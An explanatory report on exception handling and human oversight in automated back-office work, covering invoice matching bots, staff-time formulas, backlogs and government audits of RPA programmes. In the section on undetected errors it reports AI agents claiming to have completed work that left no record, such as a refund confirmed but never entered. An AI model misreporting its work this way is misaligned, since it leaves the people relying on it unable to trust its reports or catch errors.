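# Exception handling and human oversight in automated back-office work

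## What an exception is

Back-office work is the administrative work of an organisation that its customers do not see, such as accounts, billing, claims, payroll and records. Much of it involves copying information from one document or system to another and checking that the two agree, and many organisations now use software for parts of it. People still handle some cases, because the software cannot finish them or gets them wrong, or because the organisation wants a named person to be responsible for the decision. Exception handling is settling the cases on which the software stops. Human oversight includes exception handling, as well as checking the work the software completed and maintaining the software.

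Paying suppliers is a useful example because the checks are old and explicit. Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, described how the accounting office of a large corporation did this on paper in 1979. The procurement office sent out a purchase order, and the accounting office filed a copy. The receiving department ticked off the goods on its own copy as they arrived. When the supplier's invoice came, a clerk put the three documents together and checked price, quantity, sales tax and account numbers before anyone paid. This is usually called three-way matching, and accounting software can now make the comparison automatically. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation*, a help page for one such package, the quantity on the invoice must match the quantity received, and the unit price must match the one on the order to within a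 tolerance the firm chooses.

### How a bot and an agent do the job

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that carries out fixed, rule-based steps through the same screens and logins a clerk would use. A bot is one RPA program, or one running copy of it. *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?* (Vu, Leopold and van der Aa, 2025) distinguishes attended bots, which an employee starts when needed, from unattended bots, which run back-office processes on a schedule or when an earlier step triggers them.

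Suppose a firm has ordered 100 desk lamps at 20.00 each, its receiving desk has recorded 100 lamps, and the supplier bills 100 lamps at 20.00. An unattended bot takes the invoice from a queue, a list of waiting cases. It logs in to the accounting system, reads the invoice's order number, price and quantity, and looks up the order and the delivery receipt. It then checks that the quantities match and that the billed price is no more than 5% above the order price. The invoice passes both checks, so the bot enters it for payment, marks the item as done and records the work in a log. Handling a case from start to finish without human involvement is called straight-through processing.

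An AI agent is software built on a large language model that chooses its own steps toward a goal and acts in other systems. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, gave a bot and an agent the same job, fetching mammography and breast ultrasound reports from a laboratory's web portal. For the bot, programmers wrote out every interaction with the page in advance. The agent received a task in plain English, with the patient's name, the login details and an order of work, and its language model chose each action based on the page's content. The two designs still overlapped, because the agent relied on ordinary fixed code to filter the exams and capture the file. Bots can also rely on agents. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that many established RPA platforms now include steps that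 call an AI agent, for instance to draft a reply to a customer or route a message to the right employee.

### Business and application exceptions

An exception is a case that the automation stops on or hands over because it cannot complete the case under its rules or instructions. The lamp invoice can become an exception in several ways.

Suppose the supplier bills 23.00 a lamp, 15% above the order price. The invoice fails the price rule, so the bot sets it aside with a note of the reason. Someone then has to find out whether the supplier overcharged or the buyer agreed to a new price and never updated the order. Sage Intacct's *2026 R2 intelligent 3 way matching automation* describes a similar case, in which an item is ordered at $5 and billed at $8, and the user has to either edit the lines or post the discrepancy as it is.

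An exception also occurs when an invoice arrives without an order number, because the bot has nothing to look up. According to the help page *Matching of PO Invoices*, Dooap's invoicing software can match an invoice automatically only if it captures the order number and someone confirmed the order before the invoice arrived. Otherwise, a person can match the invoice by hand.

An exception can occur even when the invoice is perfect. An overnight update to the accounting system may have moved the button the bot clicks. *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on exceptions in AI workflows, treats this brittleness as the core weakness of RPA, since even a renamed form field is enough to make a bot fail. Finally, the accounting system may freeze until the bot's time limit runs out, even though the screen hasn't changed.

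The wrong price and the missing number are business exceptions, in which the case breaks a rule or lacks something the rules need. The moved button and the timeout are application exceptions, which some firms call system exceptions. In these, the case is sound, but the software or a system it depends on has failed. UiPath, a large RPA vendor, makes this distinction in its documentation because it affects whether a retry is useful. Its queues can retry application exceptions automatically, since a second attempt may well succeed once a frozen application recovers. By default, they do not retry business exceptions, because trying again won't fill in a phone number's missing digit, and somebody has to correct the data.

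The moved button fits this scheme badly. It counts as an application exception, but a retry won't help, because the bot will miss the button on every invoice in the queue until someone edits the bot. A layout change can therefore stop a thousand valid invoices in a morning, while a price mismatch takes one person's attention once.

Figures on the mix of business and system exceptions are scarce. One comes from Xchanging, a British outsourcing firm whose bots worked about 70,000 cases a month. In *Robotic process automation*, Willcocks, Lacity and Craig (2017) quote its project lead as saying that about 7% were left to people, mainly business exceptions and things that users did not want the bots to do. He called system exceptions "incredibly low". This is a manager's account of his own project, given in an interview. Blue Prism, which supplied the software, sponsored the research.

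### Undetected errors

An undetected error is a case that the automation completes wrongly and does not flag. Suppose the software that reads the lamp invoice misreads order number 4417 as 4471, which is another open order with the same supplier, also for 100 lamps at 20.00. The invoice passes every rule, so the bot charges the wrong department and logs the case as a success.

The same fault can cause an exception or an undetected error, depending on how it affects the software. A bot stops if an update removes a field, but if the update swaps two fields, it may type the tax into the freight box and carry on. Something similar happened to the bot that Schulz and colleagues built. Over two rounds, it collected all 142 correct reports and five wrong documents. The researchers traced the errors to a step that sometimes selected the wrong frame on the page, or one that was still loading. The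 agent, which ran on a small and now old model, collected 11 wrong documents and missed five correct ones. Yet both programs scored 100% on every step the researchers tracked, which were login, patient search and complete download. The agent's download score is hard to reconcile with the five missing reports, unless finding them in the second round counted as completing the download. Either way, a manager who saw only the step scores would have had no reason to check the documents.

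Agents add another kind of exception, in which the software reports work that it did not do. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success, as when an airline agent confirms a refund that is not recorded in the database. After a crash, a refusal or a handoff, by contrast, somebody at least knows that the case is open. Mistakes in the work itself can be just as hard to notice. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes database queries that run without errors but group the figures by the wrong key or leave out an exclusion the user asked for.

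*AutoBuddy* (2026) reports a test of AI agents on 4,943 tasks in a simulated workplace, in which these failures outnumbered the visible ones. The agents completed about half the tasks outright. In 17.9% they stopped to ask or reported themselves blocked, which makes those cases exceptions. They produced wrong or incomplete content in 15.0%, acted on the wrong record, audience or channel in 10.2%, and claimed to have done work that left no gradable change in 5.3%. Those last three groups make up 30.5% of tasks. The graders could detect these failures because they had the right answers, which an accounts department does not have.

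### Hard cases

Suppose the lamp invoice times out, and a second attempt a minute later goes through. One attempt failed, but the case was completed without a person's help, so it is not an exception. UiPath's queues label an item Retried after the failed attempt, then Successful or Failed once the robot has finished with it. Firms that count failed attempts will therefore report higher exception rates than firms that count failed cases, even if their bots are identical. If 50 of 1,000 invoices time out once and 45 of them succeed on the retry, 50 invoices have hit an application exception but only five need a person. A successful retry can also pay the supplier twice, if the system recorded the first payment just before it froze. The application exception has then become an undetected error. Schulz and colleagues kept a history file of finished downloads so that their programs would not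 process the same exam again.

Sometimes the software could finish a case, but policy forbids it. UiPath's *Handling Errors*, an undated post on the vendor's blog, describes a robot that handles checks under $1,000 and reports a $3,000 check for later review. The check is still an exception, because the limit is one of the robot's rules and the case cannot end until a person acts. If the firm had a manager approve every payment, approval would be a normal step, and a check that went through it would be neither an exception nor straight-through processing. A drawback of counting checks over the limit as exceptions is that a firm can lower its exception rate by raising the limit to $5,000, without improving the robot.

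A wrong payment discovered seven months later is harder to classify, because writers define "exception" differently. Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, define exceptions as cases that computer systems "cannot process correctly without manual intervention". By that definition, the payment was an exception that nobody caught. The narrower definition requires the automation to stop or hand the case to a person, so the payment counts as an undetected error even after someone discovers it. The narrower definition is more useful for measurement because the bot logged the payment as a success that month, and discovering the error later doesn't change the exception rate the firm reported at the time.

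Strong and Miller show how common such late discoveries can be. They studied order processing at a large American electronics manufacturer that handled about 100,000 orders a year. About 8% of orders left the department with an exception nobody had caught. Most of these exceptions surfaced in the factory, but others reached customers as late deliveries or products that did not work. Uncaught exceptions in invoices are probably less likely to be discovered, because a supplier who has been paid twice may keep quiet, although one who is still waiting for payment will send a reminder.

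### What a low exception rate can mean

The exception rate is the share of cases that become exceptions. It depends on how many cases the software cannot complete correctly, and also on how many of those it notices. Let *d* be the share of cases it cannot complete correctly, *c* the share of those that it catches, and *f* the share of sound cases that it stops needlessly. Then:

exception rate = *dc* + (1 − *d*)*f*

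undetected error rate = *d*(1 − *c*)

Two firms with 10,000 invoices each could both report an exception rate of 2% and straight-through processing of 98%, even though one has 800 wrong entries in its books and the other has 10. At the first firm, the invoices are messy and the checks are poor. The bot cannot handle 1,000 of the invoices correctly, but it stops only 200 and processes the other 800. At the second firm, the bot cannot handle 200 invoices correctly. It stops 190 of them, plus 10 sound ones by mistake, and processes the 10 it should have stopped.

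Settings can move a firm from one position towards the other without anyone intending it. With a price tolerance of 20% instead of 5%, the lamps at 23.00 pass without being flagged. By default, the Microsoft package has a unit-price tolerance of zero, so it flags any price above the order price, but it lets lower prices pass.

Xchanging's success rate of 93%, against an original target of 80%, is hard to interpret for this reason. It was partly the result of good work, since the team kept refining its bots after launch. In one process, staff also put the brokers' data into a standard template before the bot read it, which must have removed some faults. Willcocks and colleagues write that the bot did this job without error, but they describe no audit of what it completed. At the electronics manufacturer, every order needed some manual intervention, which looks far worse by the same measure,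 but 92% of orders left the department with no errors that anyone later found.

Only reviewing completed cases can distinguish the two kinds of low rate, and more automatic checks may not be a substitute. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed the silent failures of a personal-assistant agent that ran under 4,286 software tests and 827 governance checks. People who looked at the output caught roughly 70% of the failures, while the automatic checks showed no fault during most incidents. The study covers only one system, which did not do back-office work, but an invoice bot whose checks miss the same errors it does would fail in the same way.

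### The work that stays with people

Resolving exceptions is the most visible part. Suchman recorded a clerk and her supervisor working on a past-due invoice for two items of an eight-item order. The purchase order was missing, and although the receiving department had marked all eight items as delivered, the file showed payment for only two others. They searched the supplier's payment folder, and the clerk noticed that one paid invoice was only a second page, with tax that did not fit the single item listed. The missing first page had to cover the other four items, so the firm had already paid for them, and the supervisor told her to ring the supplier for a copy. No rule for matching invoices contains those steps. Vendors now aim software at such cases. The catalogue in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes an agent that settles invoice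 exceptions itself or suggests to the user how to settle them. If the agent settles one correctly, the bot has still had an exception, but no person has had to work on it.

Reviewing completed cases is the only one of these jobs meant to find undetected errors. At the electronics manufacturer, a computer system assigned each part of an order to a factory, but it ignored the rule that components in the same cabinet must come from the same place. It flagged nothing, so staff read every line of every order and corrected the assignments by hand. They knew how the system usually behaved and were fairly quick at making the corrections. The amount of review work depends on how many cases a firm chooses to check, while the amount of work resolving exceptions depends on how many cases the software stops on, so the two need separate entries in any calculation of staff time.

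Maintaining the automation means repairing bots when screens change, updating their rules and checking that they run. Xchanging trained four people to build and change its automations. At first it had two more people to put the changes into daily operation, a job it later gave to a team in India. Neglecting maintenance creates work of the other two kinds. Strong and Miller expected exception handling to grow over time as an organisation's products, prices and policies changed and the rules in its software did not.

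## How exceptions turn into staff time

Resolving exceptions, reviewing completed cases and maintaining the software all take hours. A firm can add these up and compare the total with the hours the same work took by hand. Let *N* be the number of cases in a month and *t*₀ the minutes a person needed for each case before automation, so the manual time is *N*·*t*₀. After automation, the human time is:

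*H* = *N*[*e*·*t*ₑ + (1 − *e*)·*s*·*t*ᵣ] + *M*

The exception rate is *e*, and each exception takes a person *t*ₑ minutes. The software completes the remaining 1 − *e* of cases, and someone reviews a fraction *s* of those, at *t*ᵣ minutes each. Maintenance takes time *M*, which does not depend directly on the number of cases.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are assumptions. An accounts department receives 10,000 invoices a month, and each takes five minutes to process by hand, for a total of 833 hours. The firm then installs a bot that stops on 15% of the invoices, and each of these exceptions takes 15 minutes to resolve. Staff also check a random 10% of the invoices the bot completed, spending two minutes on each, and maintenance takes 160 hours.

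| Work | Calculation | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving exceptions | 1,500 × 15 minutes | 375 |
| Reviewing completed invoices | 850 × 2 minutes | 28 |
| Maintaining the bot | | 160 |
| Total | | 563 |

The bot completes 85% of the invoices, but staff hours fall by only 32%. If exceptions took five minutes each and no time went to review or maintenance, staff time would fall by 85%, or 708 hours. The extra ten minutes on each exception take up 250 of those hours, maintenance takes 160 and review takes 28.

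Each additional percentage point on the exception rate adds about 25 hours of staff time a month. At a rate of about 26%, the bot would save this department no time, even though it would still finish 74% of the invoices by itself.

Review takes little time in the example only because staff check so little. If they spent two minutes on every completed invoice, review would take 283 hours and the total would be 818 hours, almost as much as doing everything by hand. The formula also doesn't show whether a two-minute check would find an error.

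Volume matters because maintenance takes a fixed number of hours. At 3,000 invoices a month, the department would need 281 hours with the bot and 250 without it. At 100,000, the bot would cut the hours by about 50%. The saving could never exceed 52% at any volume, because exceptions and reviews increase with the number of invoices.

*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) gives almost the same account of the internal reviews that companies carry out before they buy or release software. One of its examples, also based on assumed figures, is a type of review that occurs five times a month. These reviews take 120 hours a month by hand and 174 after automation, because 66 hours of support are spread over only five cases. At 95 reviews a month, the automated version needs 7% less labour than the manual one.

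Canale's account also includes rework, which the formula above leaves out. If 1% of the invoices the bot completed turn out to be wrong and each takes an hour to correct, rework adds 85 hours and the saving drops from 32% to 22%. An error adds no hours until someone discovers it.

### Why an exception takes longer than an ordinary case

The example depends most on the assumption that an exception takes three times as long as an ordinary invoice. One reason to expect a difference like this is that software works best on invoices that are complete and match their orders, and those were also the quickest to process by hand. The invoices left for people would therefore have taken longer than average even without a bot.

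Canale gives this a precise form. Let *T* be the time a case took by hand, and *p*(*T*) the chance that a case of that length becomes an exception. The share of the old labour that sits in the exceptions is then:

φ = *e* + Cov(*T*, *p*(*T*)) / *t*₀

When longer cases are more likely to become exceptions, the covariance is positive and people keep a larger share of the work than of the cases. If 20% of cases become exceptions, and those cases took twice the average time before automation, they accounted for 40% of the labour, so automating all the other cases could remove at most 60% of it.

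The other reason is that whoever resolves an exception has to reconstruct what the software did. A clerk who has handled an invoice from the start knows what she has checked, but someone who takes it over from a bot first has to read the log and find out whether the bot entered anything before it stopped. Canale accounts for this added effort with a multiplier. If it raises the time per exception by half, the 20% of cases that used to take 40% of the labour now take the equivalent of 60% of the old total. The same two factors give the 15 minutes in the worked example, since 5 × 2 × 1.5 = 15.

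Canale's results are very sensitive to how long exceptions take and how much review, rework and support the system needs, none of which he measured. His hypothetical example is a group of review teams with 140 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee. About 23% of their cases become exceptions, and these accounted for 47% of the original labour. Depending on the values assumed for these factors, the teams need between 44 and 169 FTEs after automation, even though the share of cases automated stays the same.

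*MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a deployed system that reads invoices with AI and sends the doubtful ones to a person. Reviewing a flagged document took about 45 seconds on average, compared with around 120 seconds to process the same invoices by hand. The reviewer sees the document beside the extracted data, with the doubtful fields highlighted, and may only have to correct one of them. Finding out why a supplier billed 23.00 for a lamp ordered at 20.00 is a much bigger job. The time per exception therefore depends heavily on whether the software has misread a correct invoice or the invoice itself is wrong.

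Gosmar and Zenezini's other figures need more care. They report that the system automated 97% of 955 documents, but that counts all 926 documents that stayed within the system, including some that people reviewed. They also project that a firm with 100,000 invoices a year could go from 23 full-time equivalents to 7. At 120 seconds each, 100,000 invoices take 3,333 hours, or about a year's work for two people, yet they assign 20 people to manual data entry and validation. Reviewing 15% of the invoices at 45 seconds each takes 188 hours a year, yet they assign five people to it. They say that the staffing figures include overhead beyond direct processing, but that overhead would have to be many times the direct processing time. Gosmar is head of AI at Tesisquare, the company whose engineers helped build the system.

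### Exception rates and handling times in practice

The longest-running figures on invoice exceptions come from Ardent Partners, a research firm that surveys accounts payable managers every year. An infographic from the software company Corcentric (2023) gives Ardent's average exception rate as 20.7%. The rate was 11.2% at the best performers, which Ardent defines as the fifth of firms with the lowest costs and shortest processing times, and 27.4% at the others. Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026) gives an average of 18.4% for the 2025 survey. Bartolini's *AP in 2026* (2026) reports 19.9% from an Ardent survey of 194 managers, sponsored by the payments company Bottomline. With samples of around 200, these small changes may be noise, and the averages show no steady fall.

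The table puts some of these rates into the worked example and leaves the other assumptions unchanged.

| Exception rate | Where it comes from | Hours a month | Change from 833 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | Best performers, Corcentric | 470 | −44% |
| 15% | Assumed | 563 | −32% |
| 19.9% | Average, Bartolini | 684 | −18% |
| 27.4% | Other firms, Corcentric | 869 | +4% |

These are only illustrations, because the surveys include departments that still do much of their work by hand. Even so, the gap between the best performers and the rest is large enough to determine whether the imaginary department saves or loses time.

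Even when the exception rate is low, staff may also have to handle many of the other invoices. Bartolini's respondents process only 38.3% of invoices straight through. If 19.9% are exceptions, about 42% are neither. Presumably many of these need routine work, such as typing in a paper invoice or obtaining an approval, which the formula doesn't include. If this work took two minutes an invoice, it would add 139 hours to the 684 in the table and nearly eliminate the saving.

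It is unclear whether automation tends to raise or lower the exception rate. In *Why Benchmark Your AP Performance?*, a conference talk for accounts payable managers, Scheer (2026) puts the rate at 8% without automation and 12% to 18% with it. Scheer works for IOFM, which certifies accounts payable staff, and calls the figures "directional". Scheer also gives automated departments the lowest grade if their exception rate is above 5% or 6%, depending on the type of company, so the talk's own typical rates for automated departments would get that grade. The trade magazine Treasury & Risk gives the usual industry target as exceptions below 10%, with 80% of invoices going straight through.

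Scheer's explanations for the rise in the exception rate are plausible. Software catches mismatches that clerks missed, and it applies tolerances strictly where a clerk would have accepted a price that was close enough. Catching more mismatches may be worth the extra work. Scheer also argues that the rate worsens because automation takes the easy invoices and leaves people with the complex ones. That is true only if a firm divides its exceptions by the number of invoices people handle. If it divides by all invoices, automating the easy ones leaves the rate unchanged but raises the average time per exception. In either case, Scheer says, existing staff absorb the additional work, and the cost of rework does not show up in the firm's cost per invoice.

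Handling times are much harder to find than exception rates. Bartolini's respondents reported that 29.4% of staff time goes on answering suppliers' inquiries, and Ardent Partners had earlier attributed much of this kind of work to exceptions. A firm that times only the on-screen correction will miss the time staff spend on the phone with suppliers. Fixing exceptions one by one may also keep the exception rate high. Bartolini (2025), in *The State of ePayables 2025*, argues that when staff work out causes by hand, the solution is difficult to reuse, so they solve the same problem again.

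CVS Health's *Aetna reduces claims processing time by more than 20 percent with AI* reports this reduction for complex medical claims that need manual review. The company is describing its own system, and processing time may mean the wait for payment rather than minutes of staff work. If it means staff work, a 20% cut in the invoice example would reduce the time per exception from 15 minutes to 12 and raise the total saving from 32% to 41%.

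Insurers can also deny claims after the software has submitted them. AJMC (2025), a health-care publication, reports a survey in which 41% of providers had at least 10% of their claims denied, and 90% of denied claims needed some human review before resubmission. A denied claim counts as rework rather than an exception if the billing software submitted it without stopping, but correcting it still takes staff time.

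Some business cases for automation make no separate allowance for staff time spent on exceptions. In *A Data-Driven Framework for Identifying and Prioritizing RPA Opportunities in Healthcare Processes*, Gomez and Castillo (2026) calculate labour savings by subtracting the average handling time after automation from the time before it, then multiplying by volume and hourly pay. In their example, which uses synthetic data, the time per claim falls from four minutes to half a minute, saving $252,000 a year on 180,000 claims at $24 an hour. If just one claim in 30 needed 15 minutes of staff time, those claims alone would use up the half-minute average. If 10% of claims needed an extra 12 minutes, the labour saving would fall to $165,600. The project would still pay for itself within about two months in their model, mostly because they expect it to prevent $364,500 worth of errors. They also calculate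 a payback period of 3.2 months for invoice matching, again without a separate allowance for invoices that fail to match.

### Backlogs

The staffing formula gives a monthly average, but exceptions do not arrive evenly. The department in the example receives 500 invoices a day over 20 working days, and 75 a day normally become exceptions. Suppose its staff can clear 90 exceptions a day, which leaves a margin of 15.

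One morning the accounting system's screen changes, and the bot fails on all 500 invoices. It leaves half-finished entries in the system, so running the invoices again after the repair could pay some suppliers twice. The staff therefore have to process all 500 themselves. They clear 90 that day, leaving 410. From the next day the bot works normally, but it still produces 75 new exceptions a day, so the backlog shrinks by only 15 a day. Clearing it takes about 27 working days, which is over a month.

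The recovery time depends heavily on the margin. If the staff could clear 100 exceptions a day, they would catch up in 16 days, but at 80 a day they would need 84 days. A department staffed for exactly 75 a day would never catch up without overtime or outside help. But the margin of 15 exceptions a day amounts to 75 hours a month, and paying for it reduces the saving in the worked example from 32% to 23%.

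The 27-day estimate is based on each stranded invoice taking as long as a normal exception. This is probably too pessimistic, because 425 of the 500 have nothing wrong with them. If the staff could pick those out and process them at the old speed of five minutes each, they would recover in under nine days. Having the bot rerun them would help even more, but this is safe only if the bot keeps a reliable record of what it has already entered.

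In February 2024, a ransomware attack caused a much larger backlog of this kind at Change Healthcare, an American company that passes claims and payments between health-care providers and insurers. CAQH (2025), which tracks the cost of health-care administration, describes how staff submitted claims by hand during the outage. When the electronic connections returned, insurers often worked through the accumulated payments in phases, or paid providers in advance. As with the changed button, the people who had to take over worked in departments that relied on software for most of the volume.

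### Two projects from before AI agents

*Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) gives staffing figures for two RPA projects, one at a large firm that sells to other businesses and one at a hospital. The figures come from interviews with managers, not time records. The researchers were also proposing an AI system to replace RPA, so they had reason to emphasize RPA's problems.

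At the business-to-business firm, 5 FTEs and a bot did the invoice processing that had needed 20 FTEs. Two FTEs monitored the bot continuously, fixing faults, adding new invoice formats and inspecting its output. It is unclear from the paper whether these two were among the five, so the staff reduction was either 75% or 65%, not counting the hours an outside firm spent checking the work in batches. The checking made sense because a wrongly processed invoice could cost the firm tens of thousands of dollars.

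The bot was only 60% accurate at first, and reaching 95% took six months. In the worked example, if the bot had stopped on 40% of invoices, the department would have needed 1,180 hours a month, compared with 833 without a bot. At 5%, it would have needed 317 hours, 62% less than without a bot, which is close to what the firm reported. The comparison is rough because it treats every error as an exception, and some of the bot's mistakes may have gone through without stopping it.

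Getting that far took a year of development, $150,000 for the vendor, $100,000 for consultants, and three FTEs to connect the bot to the firm's systems. Even if those three worked on it for the whole year, a reduction of 13 to 15 FTEs would save as much staff time within about three months. The firm still decided not to automate other processes with RPA. Its managers had found the project too painful, and they thought it was feasible to automate only about half of the other processes they wanted to.

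The hospital saved far less. After about 18 months of work, its bot handled two narrow billing tasks for one insurer and one department, and saved an estimated 0.2 FTE, or about one day a week. Quarterly updates to the hospital's records system and frequent changes to insurers' websites kept breaking the bot until the hospital built a dedicated connection for it. The hospital had too few staff to watch the bot, so it paid the vendor to do so. Hospital managers still had to review the outputs for compliance, and it is unclear whether the 0.2 FTE accounts for their time. Canale's method would also count the vendor's hours, since that work was moved to a supplier rather than eliminated, and by that count the bot may not have saved any labour.

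## How many automation projects are abandoned

The hospital in the last example kept its billing bot even though the bot saved only about a day's work a week, but other organisations abandon their automation projects. Abandonment means giving up on an automation before it delivers its planned benefit, whether it is unfinished, finished but never used, or already in use. Published figures on how often this happens are hard to compare because many also count projects that were disappointing but not abandoned.

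A project counts as abandoned if the organisation cancels it before anyone uses the software, never uses the finished bot, or retires the bot within months. A programme that runs a few bots successfully but never builds more is not abandoned, and neither is a bot that runs every day but saves far less time than the organisation reports, because the software is still doing some of the work.

Suppose a firm starts ten bots. It cancels three during development, finishes one that nobody uses, and retires another after four months. The other five run every day, but two of them save only half the hours the firm expected. The failure rate is 30% if only cancellations count, 50% if the unused and retired bots also count, and 70% if the two underperforming bots are included. A survey about scaling would also list the firm among those that never got past ten bots, although the firm may have run out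 of work that suits a bot.

### Where the 30 to 50% figure comes from

The most quoted failure rate for initial RPA projects comes from *Get ready for robots*, a short paper by Chris Lamberton that the consultancy EY published in 2016. Lamberton writes that EY has seen "as many as 30 to 50%" of initial projects fail, but he does not give the number of projects or explain what counts as failing. EY had worked on RPA in 20 countries, and companies often called it in after a first attempt had failed.

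A consultancy that rescues automation projects sees an unrepresentative sample of them. Suppose 100 companies try RPA and 20 fail. If the consultancy works with ten of the failures and ten of the successes, half of the projects it sees have failed, compared with a fifth of all projects. A failure rate based on its projects could also be too low, since some companies presumably drop a pilot without telling any consultant.

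By 2019 EY was attributing the figure to "an EY study", both in *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019), a notice for one of its own articles, and in the article itself. Both also dropped the words "as many as", which turned an upper estimate into an ordinary range.

EY's explanation also changed. In 2016 it mostly blamed poor planning, in a paper whose subtitle said that planning makes the difference. In the later article, which is about risk management, EY says the root cause is usually a lack of attention to risk and internal controls. It gives the example of an investment bank whose bot was supposed to email trade confirmations to customers, but the address fields were empty.

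The 2016 figure is reasonable evidence that first attempts at RPA often went wrong among companies that dealt with EY, a large consultancy. It is not a failure rate for RPA in general, and it doesn't cover later projects or bots that firms retire after years of use. EY had a commercial reason to emphasise failure because it sold help with troubled programmes, but it also sold new RPA projects and insisted that the technology worked.

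Lamberton's list of ten common mistakes, most of them organisational, is more useful than his percentage. Companies leave RPA to the IT department, or run a successful pilot without a business case and then cannot tell the board where to use bots next or what they will cost. They forget to decide who will run the bots once they are live. In some companies the bot works, but the staff it was meant to free "drift off" into other tasks. Customers may get better service as a result, but the planned savings don't appear, so the next phase does not get approval.

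The mistake most closely related to exception handling is trying to automate too much of a process. EY recommends starting with the 70% that is lowest in value and leaving the other 30% to people, because automating the rest often requires "convoluted exception handling". In its example, a simple data-cleaning pilot that should take two to four weeks takes 10 to 15. Heavy software procedures add about four weeks, rework by poorly trained staff adds two or three, and automating the hard 30% adds two to four, which is between a quarter and just over a third of the delay. These durations are illustrative rather than measured. EY adds that such delays often give senior managers a reason to withdraw their support, so exceptions can end a project before the bot goes live.

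### Audits of three US agencies

Government auditors have better evidence than consultants because they can ask an agency which bots it is using and speak to their intended users. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) did this for its report *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023). HUD started its automation programme in 2018, and in March 2022 it reported 14 bots in production, saving 13,644 hours of work a year. The inspectors found seven distinct bots in use, saving 1,015 hours, or 7% of the claimed total.

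Grouping the 14 bots by status shows where the other hours went.

| Status | Bots on HUD's list | Hours a year, HUD's claim | Hours a year, inspectors' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 9, which work as 7 | 2,014 | 1,015 |
| Finished but not yet used | 3 | 11,300 | 0 |
| Never used and abandoned | 2 | 330 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13,644 | 1,015 |

About 8% of the missing hours came from bots that were running but saved less than claimed. Almost all the rest came from three bots that nobody had started using. One of these made up two thirds of the department's entire claim and was meant to save 9,100 hours a year by summarising reports on money the department had committed but not yet paid out. Building it took about three years, and by then staff had processed the transactions by hand. Officials thought it might save 952 hours a year if they ever needed it again. Another of the three was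 supposed to save 2,100 hours by emailing a survey form to grant recipients, but the department later cut back the plan and the expected saving fell to 24 hours.

One of the abandoned bots sent notification emails to grant recipients. HUD spent at least $104,811 on it, and after more than a year of development officials decided it was impractical and no better than mail merge in Microsoft's office software. The department had also dropped at least nine other bots during planning or development. Adding those to the 12 distinct bots on its list gives 21, of which it had abandoned at least 11, or slightly over half. Some of the nine may have been little more than plans.

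The bots in use saved little time. EY advised companies to automate a process only if it would save at least half of one full-time employee's time (roughly 1,000 hours a year). HUD's seven bots together saved about that much. One of them, which reassigned employees' roles in a computer system, cost at least $408,238 and was expected to save 316 hours a year. The inspectors put this at about $250 per hour saved over five years. HUD spent at least $489,885 on another bot, meant to remind employees to take overdue security training. It was expected to save 100 hours a year, but after more than 18 months of work nobody was using it. The inspectors thought the department could have done the job with its existing spreadsheet and email software.

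The HUD Office of Inspector General identified weak management as the main cause. The department took its savings figures from early estimates and did not check them after launch. Only two federal employees managed the programme, both with other duties, and they didn't know that offices had stopped using two of the bots. HUD let its main RPA contract expire in March 2022, which left nobody with the capacity to build new bots or properly repair old ones. The inspectors' own total is also an estimate, since it relies on users' reports rather than timed work, but the users had no obvious reason to understate it.

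The HUD inspectors cited the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for the federal government, as an example of what a good programme could achieve. GSA had reportedly built over 100 bots that saved 430,000 hours a year, though the inspectors noted that they had not tested this figure. *GSA's RPA Success Story Provides a Template for Widespread Agency Adoption*, a trade article from GovernmentCIO Media & Research, quotes the programme's manager as saying that its 75 automations freed an average of about 3,400 hours each, well above the target of 2,000.

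GSA said in its 2020 financial report that over 70 bots saved it more than 240,000 hours a year. In November 2023, its inspector general published an audit titled *GSA's Robotic Process Automation Program Lacks Evidence to Support Claimed Savings*. The audit examined whether the bots had freed up working hours and cut costs, and found that GSA lacked evidence for the savings it claimed.

The programme may still have produced savings, and the figure of 240,000 hours may not have been too high. Lack of evidence is a weaker criticism than the one HUD received, but it is serious for a programme that others were supposed to copy.

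The auditors told GSA to measure the hours its bots saved in a way that others could check, and to track what each bot cost to develop. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (June 2026) found that the agency had taken appropriate action on both. The reviewers read the agency's new procedures and did limited testing of how it applied them. They did not recalculate the savings, so no audited figure has replaced the original 240,000 hours.

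The third audit concerns a bot that worked but many employees did not use. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) launched it in May 2019 to collect the information its contract staff need to decide whether a supplier is fit to receive a contract. The IRS expected the bot to save 11,250 hours a year. *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, estimated that the bot saved 2,740 hours in its first year, on 1,096 contracts. Staff may have done the same checks by hand on another 1,618 contracts.

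All 224 contract staff had received training, but managers had chosen not to make the bot compulsory because it was their first RPA project and they wanted "a grass roots acceptance". The IRS promised more training sessions after the audit.

Low use explains only part of the shortfall. Going by the auditors' figures, the bot saved two and a half hours per contract, so using it on the other 1,618 contracts would have saved about 4,000 more hours. That would have brought the total to around 6,800, still 40% below the forecast. So the original estimate was probably too high as well, like many of HUD's other estimates.

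### Projects that stop during development

The audits contain little about projects that organisations stop during development, because HUD's inspectors concentrated on bots the department had reported as live. Consultants' case studies cover more of these. McKinsey's *How to avoid the three common execution pitfalls that derail automation programs* describes a global bank with a multimillion-dollar business case for automation, beginning with RPA. The bank's estimate of the value it could capture in the first year fell from 80% to 50%, then to 30%, and finally to less than 10% once development was under way. The project lost momentum. The bank then spent more than a year developing a platform that combined RPA with AI, and much the same thing happened.

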